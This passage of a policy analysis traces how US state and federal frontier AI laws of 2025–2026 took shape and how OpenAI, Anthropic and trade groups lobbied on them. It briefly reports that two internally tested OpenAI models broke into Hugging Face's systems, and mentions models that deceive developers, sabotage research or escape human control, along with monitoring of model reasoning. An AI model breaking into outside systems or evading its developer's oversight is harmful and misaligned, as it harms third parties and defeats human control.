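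The enacted law contains a narrower and much stricter version of Lehane's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, the state treats it as meeting California's reporting duty to the extent that it complies with that standard. Neither the EU Code nor a private agreement with CAISI can qualify. The framework requirement, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules still apply.

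The clause also makes failure to meet the chosen federal standard a violation of California law. A developer that chose to follow a federal guidance document would be legally bound by it in California, even if the document itself were voluntary. Lehane, by contrast, had wanted a voluntary agreement to release companies from a state duty.

In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Governor Newsom called this clause a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. He encouraged legislators to align the law with any federal standards Congress adopted, while keeping SB 53's "high bar". OpenAI did not endorse the law but said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI's wording makes the clause sound like most of what the company had asked for, though the clause is narrow.

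### Meta, Google and the trade groups

Companies opposed SB 53 less publicly than they had opposed SB 1047. Transformer reported that they mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office instead of publishing them. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to the patchwork of state laws.

Legislators made large concessions in the weeks before the vote, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says were meant to address opponents' concerns. Besides dropping the audits, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.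 Gizmodo, citing Politico, attributes a softening of the disclosure rules partly to the technology industry, but the public record does not show which company asked for which change.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In their joint letter, they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They said existing law already protected whistleblowers. They also objected that the bill largely spared smaller developers, which they said could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

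The last objection has some merit, and Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But it is awkward coming from groups that represent large technology companies, because OpenAI was asking at the same time for smaller developers to be exempt. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would support the trade groups' position and oppose OpenAI's. The groups' objection is only weak evidence of such a plan, though, because they may have been looking for any argument that would slow the bill.

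The objections quoted in the committee's analysis do not include a substitution argument. None of them claims that voluntary frameworks were good enough.

Other trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed SB 53 outright. According to Gizmodo, these two groups' members include companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's own view of the bill is hard to establish. The Markup (2025) found that Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and publicly stated a position on only one, about checking users' ages online. Google paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators on its behalf.

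Meta praised the law as "a positive step" toward balanced regulation only after Newsom had signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta had launched its California super PAC about a month earlier. A company risks very little by praising a law that has already passed, so Meta's political spending is better evidence of its position than its statement is.

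### Anthropic's endorsement

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. This time it attached no conditions and encouraged California to pass the bill, even though TechNet, which had Anthropic as a member, was still asking for changes.

Anthropic said it supported SB 53 mainly because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It also argued that, without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If all large developers had to disclose the same things, it reasoned, none could gain an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

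This is one of the clearest cases of codification in the record, but the argument about competition is only partly convincing. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its safety program but still lets it weaken the program if it publishes and explains the change.

The law is closer to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024 than the final version of SB 1047 was.

| Anthropic's position in July 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
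|---|---|
| Require a published safety plan but let the developer decide its contents | Same approach, with ten subjects to cover |
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent risks of catastrophe | Penalties for missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and unreported incidents; no separate power over imminent risks |
| Make a developer share liability if a flaw in its plan contributes to a catastrophe | No new liability |
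| No new state office for frontier models | None; an existing office receives reports |
| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the plan | Also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger |
| No identity checks on customers renting large computing clusters | None |
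| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | Excludes all lawful federal activity |

The most important difference is the missing liability rule. In 2024, Anthropic proposed liability as the alternative to state standards because it would give companies a reason to write good plans. SB 53 has neither liability nor state standards, so a developer can publish a poor framework, follow it and face no penalty under this law even if the result is a disaster. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

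When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators be able to update the rules. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Its request was similar to a provision legislators had just removed, which would have let the attorney general adjust the law's coverage. Anthropic had been much more wary of state rulemaking in 2024. Its requests came too late to affect the bill, and its support did not depend on them.

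### The RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53, and their bill was stronger in several respects. Governor Hochul did not sign it until December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. She explained in a memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

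The amendments to the RAISE Act repealed the article legislators had passed and replaced it with one largely copied from California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

| Subject | Earlier versions of RAISE | Final RAISE | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, and some cheaper ones derived from them | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as final RAISE |
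| Dangerous models | Developer must not deploy them | No such rule | No such rule |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Disclose how far it was used | Disclose how far it was used |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts of weights and failures of safety controls | Within 72 hours, but mostly for incidents that cause death or injury | Within 15 days, for the same incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected |
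| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The ban on deploying high-risk models was the biggest loss because it would have set a limit independent of the company's own framework. Neither state now has such a limit. CSIS also calls the removal of the whistleblower protections a missed opportunity, because such protections are cheap and effective.

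Some of the changes made the act broader. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier RAISE text counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it. The final version uses California's looser test of a foreseeable and material risk. It also covers models that escape human control and lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

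New York also went further than California on oversight. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers fund the office, which can write regulations and consider requiring more disclosure without new legislation. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it.

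They must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact in order to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This is a modest form of the "licensing or registration requirements" that Sam Altman suggested to Congress in 2023. It only requires registration, because the statement does not have to show that a model is safe.

New York also adopted California's clause on federal reporting standards, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each report. Neither state accepted signing the EU Code or a CAISI agreement as compliance.

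The developers' positions are harder to establish in New York than in California. Hochul asked for the amendments and gave her own reason. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to the outside evaluations without naming the opponents. Six months after Hochul signed the act, Amodei said that Anthropic had helped to pass it, but he did not say which version the company had supported. OpenAI's president helped to fund the group behind the super PAC campaign against the act's co-sponsor, Alex Bores, but the campaign is not evidence of OpenAI's official position.

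OpenAI's view became clearer after the RAISE Act was final, when Lehane praised California, New York and Illinois in a 2026 post for moving the country toward "a common baseline" for the most powerful systems. By then New York's law closely matched California's, so his praise does not mean that OpenAI would have accepted the earlier bill's ban on deployment or $30 million penalties.

### Did the frameworks make these laws possible or limit them?

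CSIS compared frontier AI laws and proposals and found that the strictest state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". It suggested that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California settled on a less controversial model, legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills toward it.

The frameworks may have made these laws possible. California and New York legislators included nearly the same finding in their laws, that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" but not all of them disclosed enough. They treated voluntary action as a reason to legislate rather than a substitute for legislation. The companies' existing practice also made the laws easier to defend. A company could hardly call a duty unworkable after doing the same thing for two years, and Anthropic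 told legislators as much. Paul Christiano and Amodei had predicted in 2023 that frameworks would help in this way.

But Wiener had also presented SB 1047 as codifying voluntary commitments, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which did not include SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its audits or its limits on release. The companies' frameworks were evidently not enough to persuade him to sign the stronger bill.

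The other reading is that the frameworks capped what legislators could achieve. In both states, most of the dropped provisions would have let someone other than the developer decide whether its safety measures were good enough. The remaining provisions mostly require developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Holden Karnofsky had conceded in 2023 that governments might "simply enshrine" company frameworks in law when they could have been more ambitious, which looks a lot like what happened here.

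The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 illustrates what the laws leave out. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have chosen differently. SB 53 was already in force, but California could have used it to penalize a general release only if the release had violated Anthropic's own framework or another of the law's disclosure duties.

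Still, the frameworks may not have caused these cuts. Companies would have opposed audits, large penalties and limits on release even without published frameworks. If the frameworks had been the main obstacle, opponents would probably have cited them as a reason to drop these provisions, but in California the trade groups mostly complained about costs, secrecy and coverage. Lehane came closest to making that argument when he pointed to OpenAI's other commitments, and legislators gave him only a small part of what he wanted.

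The laws also go beyond earlier industry practice in a few ways. For example, SB 53 requires incident reports to the state and protects whistleblowers, and OpenAI's 2023 framework had nothing comparable to either. On balance, the frameworks seem to have given legislators a model they could agree on, while lobbying and the governors' caution account for most of what the laws left out. The frameworks may also have made those omissions easier, but that effect is hard to separate from ordinary political compromise.

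In 2026, Illinois legislators went further than California's law, approving a bill that requires the outside evaluations California and New York had dropped.

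## State bills of 2026 on liability and outside audits, and OpenAI's change of position

The laws in California and New York left developers to judge their own safety measures. In 2026, Illinois legislators considered bills that would have changed this in opposite directions. SB 3444 would have let a company use its published safety framework as a defense against lawsuits, while SB 315 would make the company pay outside auditors to check whether it followed the framework. OpenAI supported both bills, though it later disowned part of its support for SB 3444.

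### The Illinois liability shield

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill's text, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by a frontier model if it met three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
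- It had published a report at release that summarized its test results and what it had done about the risks.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

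Publishing a safety framework was therefore a condition of the shield. The protocol had to summarize seven subjects, including the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security. The large developers' frameworks mostly covered these subjects already. SB 3444 set no standard for how good the tests or safeguards had to be, so a poor plan would have protected the company as well as a good one. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

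Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly for biological weapons risks, misses a serious danger and releases the model. Terrorists then use it to make a weapon that kills 200 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families could win by showing that a reasonable company would have tested more thoroughly and that better testing would have prevented the attack. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show either that the company had not met the publication conditions or that it was reckless. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a company that had looked less carefully for the danger would have been harder to sue.

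A developer that already had a similar protocol could also have met the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its models and release information about those already on the market. The models would not have had to do well in the evaluations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had proposed the same deemed-compliance idea to California in August 2025, but SB 3444 offered companies much more. Besides excusing them from duties they owed the state, as Lehane's proposal would have done, it would have protected them from liability to people they had harmed.

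PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a notable shift from mostly resisting restrictive bills to supporting a permissive one. The shift was smaller than that suggests, since OpenAI had already asked the federal government for liability protections in March 2025. SB 3444 would have given the company those protections and recognized its existing agreements, and it would have lapsed once overlapping federal rules took effect. Some limit on liability is defensible because a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do, but this bill would also have excused a developer for harm it should have foreseen.

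Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said the company had never backed the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which contained almost nothing to support besides the shield. Even a developer that published nothing would only have lost the shield's protection, without breaking the law.

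Anthropic opposed SB 3444, consistent with its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. In that letter, it wanted a developer to share liability if a flaw in its safety plan materially contributed to a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have removed that liability if the developer had published the flawed plan and followed it. Anthropic had published a framework and signed the EU Code, so it would have qualified for the liability shield as easily as OpenAI. Opposing a bill that would have protected it is better evidence of Anthropic's views than supporting a law that mainly burdened others would be.

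The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Annual audits in Illinois

Other Illinois legislators sought more outside scrutiny through *HB4705*, which would have combined audits of large frontier developers with child protection plans, whistleblower protections and a way for the public to report safety incidents. The audit requirement that became law was in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

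Most of SB 315 follows the California and New York laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's. Only the attorney general can enforce them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor should therefore notice if a company skips a test it promised to run, whereas under California's law the attorney general may never find out unless an employee reports it. But an auditor cannot fault a company for skipping a test it never promised, so the audits will reveal most about the companies with the most specific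 frameworks.

Legislators amended the bill at the request of Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the changes delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, added to what frameworks must cover, charged large developers fees and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. It is not clear who asked for which change. The liability clause is much milder than SB 3444's shield because it only avoids creating new grounds for a lawsuit, while the shield would take away existing ones.

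The NYU center describes a fierce technology lobby against SB 315 that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's support was a change from 2024, when it opposed a California bill that also required annual audits, though its letter did not object to the audits. Supporting SB 315 was also fairly easy for OpenAI because its first framework had already promised independent audits at intervals the company chose. The bill mostly turned that promise into a fixed schedule.

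### Independent evaluations in Massachusetts

In late July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate added stricter rules for frontier developers to an economic development bill. The amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), contains several deadlines that are easy to confuse.

| Requirement | Who does it | How often | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The developer | At least every 180 days | Catastrophic risks from its released models and from more capable ones it uses internally |
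| Independent evaluation | Outside evaluators | At least every 120 days, and after each risk report | How dangerous the models are, and whether the risk report is sound |
| Compliance audit | An outside auditor | Every year | Whether the developer has met its other duties under the law |

Evaluations would therefore be due about every four months, while only the company's own reports are due every six months. A developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report. A developer that published only every six months would need about four evaluations a year, while one that published every 120 days would need three.

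The evaluations would go well beyond the Illinois audits. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and could question the company. They would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research, and state whether they disagreed with the company's conclusions. They would then publish their findings, with limited redactions. If a company set too lenient a threshold for danger, an outside evaluator could tell the public.

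The amendment partly addresses Siméon Campos's 2023 complaint that the frameworks left risk unquantified. A company would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion about the risk similar to the company's, though the amendment does not require numbers.

The weakest part of the plan is probably its funding. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, yet the developer would pay them unless the state arranged other funding. The amendment bars payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. To limit this problem, the attorney general would set qualifications, explore licensing and arrange public or pooled funding if legislators provide for it. The attorney general could also publish ratings of the evaluators' work.

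PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Google opposed the bill's AI provisions, but Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. Both can be accurate, because OpenAI's August letters to legislators recommended annual audits like those in Illinois, which would leave out the more frequent evaluations. OpenAI was willing to have outsiders check whether it followed its own rules, but did not want Massachusetts to require them to judge how dangerous its models were.

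Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, defended that distinction in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), comparing the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could help defend against attacks. The evaluations would take up staff time, but the amendment does not make a developer wait for one before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The car inspection is also a poor comparison because all inspectors agree on what working brakes are, while AI has no agreed safety standards and each company decides what its auditor will inspect.

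OpenAI's argument about consistency is stronger. If several states required their own deep evaluations on different schedules, companies could spend much of their time repeating similar tests for a small number of qualified evaluators. Lehane wrote that OpenAI preferred a federal requirement for technical assessments, with common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. But no federal requirement existed, and Massachusetts would have been the only state requiring such evaluations, so they would not yet have duplicated any others.

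The trade groups CCIA and SIIA objected even to annual audits. In comments on H 5227, a Massachusetts bill that included such audits, CCIA and SIIA (2026) wrote that the audit requirements raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". Google belongs to CCIA but may not have shared every objection.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company's position had changed considerably since July 2024, when it wanted California to let developers decide what went into their safety plans and to intervene before a disaster only in narrow cases. Under the Massachusetts proposal, developers would still write their own frameworks, but outsiders would regularly judge the results. That is closer to the "testing and auditing regimes" Dario Amodei had called for at Bletchley Park than anything Anthropic asked of California.

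The proposal may still fail. The House version of the bill has no frontier AI provisions, and a committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that talks were continuing on December 3. If legislators do not agree by the time the session ends on January 5, 2027, they will have to start again.

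### What OpenAI asked for in August and September

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside the reporting rules in California's SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

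On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Lehane added in September that companies should promptly notify organizations whose systems their models had broken into.

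These requests were specific and addressed a real weakness that the break-in had exposed. But the proposed monitoring duty was narrow: it was aimed at models that attack outsiders, so it might not have covered a model that deceived its own developer or sabotaged the developer's research. OpenAI was also already starting to meet the duty it was asking for. Lehane wrote that the company had introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use.

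OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, so legislators were unlikely to be able to act on it that year. Asking for a law then was less of a risk for OpenAI than it would have been during the negotiations over SB 53 a year earlier, when it could have supported the audits that legislators eventually dropped.

On September 9, Lehane went further and called for mandatory federal rules based on what models can do. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a "purely voluntary" federal partnership that would exempt companies from state rules. Lehane now described the existing arrangement as a "fragmented system of private governance" in which frontier developers largely set their own rules. He still wanted the companies to develop voluntary standards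 together, but said these should complement rather than replace mandatory safeguards.

This explicitly rejects the substitution argument, including for OpenAI's own framework. In the same post, Lehane cited that framework as a reason the company would slow or stop work that it could not make safe, but he did not claim that it made a law unnecessary.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but The Next Web notes that the company did not support it until after Newsom had signed it. OpenAI had also said in its August post that it supported the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 1047, called that line "a little funny" at the time, though he welcomed the post's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before its release.

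### The four California bills

Lehane's post endorsed four bills that the California legislature had already passed:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 requires companies to check users' ages, assess risks, undergo independent audits and offer parental controls for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.
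- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for producing it, to follow federal screening standards, which could make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help.

As Lehane described them, none of the four included the monitoring OpenAI had requested in August.

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up its registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not perform audits covered by the law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought a separate California system would add to the patchwork of rules. Newsom also approved children's online safety measures that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from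 ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

OpenAI's endorsement could not have had much effect on SB 813 and AB 1405, because it came after the legislature had voted and on the day the governor signed them. The two laws also place few direct burdens on frontier developers. They regulate the people who would assess AI companies, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire any of them. The laws could still be useful if California later requires audits, or if developers hire the same firms for their audits in Illinois.

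Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI attributes its change of position to new evidence of danger, and this explanation has some merit. Its August request closely matched what had gone wrong in July. At about the same time, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, The Next Web reports. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have chosen less expensive measures.

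But OpenAI had started to change its position before the break-in. It was already supporting Illinois's audit bill, which Pritzker signed on July 6. The danger also does not explain why OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts evaluations in August, when it had just learned how badly a company could misjudge its own models. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

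Another possible motive is preparation for a share listing, since a company that wants to sell shares to the public has a reason to reassure investors after a security failure. The evidence for this motive is thin. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favors safe development, but that would be true of almost any company that depends on outside money, so it does not connect OpenAI's lobbying to a listing.

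Others suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory moat, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. But OpenAI wanted start-ups exempted, which counts against this theory. Lehane wrote that federal rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and most of SB 53's duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane's 2025 letter to Newsom had also warned about compliance costs for "early-stage teams".

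The theory is more plausible for competitors of OpenAI's size. Once OpenAI had begun paying for stricter monitoring, it had an interest in making other large developers pay as well. This interest need not be cynical, since a company willing to slow down for safety may reasonably worry that a competitor will use the time to overtake it. Anthropic had made much the same argument for SB 53. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

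The best-documented explanation is that OpenAI hopes to shape a national standard through the states. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards, these become a national baseline in practice, and Congress eventually writes that baseline into law. Calvin remarked that this "seems kinda like normal federalism", since Congress has often borrowed from the states. This route to a federal law is at least plausible, as CSIS finds that the state bills share core requirements and are already inspiring a possible federal bill.

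This strategy explains OpenAI's record in 2026 better than the other theories do. It accounts for why the company supported Illinois's law, which largely followed California's and New York's, and resisted the Massachusetts bill, whose evaluations would have set a higher standard for other states to copy. Lehane wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and urged states to "raise the bar", but in Massachusetts OpenAI asked legislators to match existing requirements.

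The explanations are compatible, since OpenAI's executives may have been alarmed by their own models and still have preferred a national standard that the company could accept. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Whether OpenAI has abandoned that aim depends largely on what it wants Congress to do with the state laws once a federal one exists.

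## The federal bills of 2026 and the terms companies set for overriding state law

In March 2025, OpenAI offered the federal government voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state law. A little over a year later, the Trump administration was pursuing the two parts separately. It asked Congress to override state AI laws, and it set up a voluntary testing program for companies.

### What the White House asked for and what it left voluntary

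On March 20, 2026, following Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. It wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on AI safety and discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while legislators in states with such laws criticized it.

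The trade association CCIA responded the same day. Its president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA evidently wanted a national rule, but its response did not commit it to accepting a strict one.

President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary model reviews a few days before House members released their own proposal on June 4. The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a program led by the National Security Agency that evaluates how useful models would be for cyberattacks. Other dangers, such as help with biological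 weapons, were therefore still left to the companies' own frameworks, their agreements with CAISI, and state law.

Companies soon learned that a voluntary system did not protect them from government orders. On June 12, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the decision might have been justified but objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given Anthropic no due process. A federal law could therefore offer companies some protection from the federal government as well as from the states.

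### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but this time he offered federal duties in return. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies.

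Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent verification organization, an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, to examine them twice a year. The auditors would judge whether the company's framework was adequate as well as whether the company obeyed the law. Illinois's auditors only have to check whether a company follows its own framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* puts the draft's maximum penalty at $1 million a day.

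The proposal was still much milder than licensing. It relied on private audits after training and did not let a federal agency veto a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress renewed neither the limit on states nor the federal duties, developers would again have to meet whatever the states required.

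The draft defined development broadly enough to include a company's pre-release decision about whether a model met its safety thresholds. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, neither of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. Bullock added that no existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would interpret it.

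The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules, which it thought could expose trade secrets.

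Bullock judged that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption would make it harmful overall. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules and leaves other laws alone.

His case for federal audits is strong. Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, and its law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of auditors that were too lenient. But this depends on officials wanting to do the job well, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

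### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns more duties to companies that earn and spend more.

| Company covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer: has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when it deploys a new model; report critical safety incidents |
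| Large frontier developer: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The duties above; publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | All the duties above; have a licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

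The spending test would cover some companies that California's main duties do not. A developer with $400 million in annual revenue falls below California's threshold of $500 million, but it would count as a large developer under the federal bill if it had spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years.

The federal bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. California's law sets no such requirements, which is why xAI can comply with what Bullock calls a "barebones" document. The bill would also require companies to report the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules had not covered, might have counted as a loss of control.

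Verifiers would judge very large developers against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet it if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, accounting for the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $1 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion.

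The federal standard partly addresses Siméon Campos's complaint that safety frameworks never specified how much risk was acceptable, but it is lenient because it would allow more danger from more valuable models. OpenAI's 2023 framework set a fixed limit on risk, with no exception for useful models. The federal standard would still be harder to evade in one respect, because someone outside the company would apply it.

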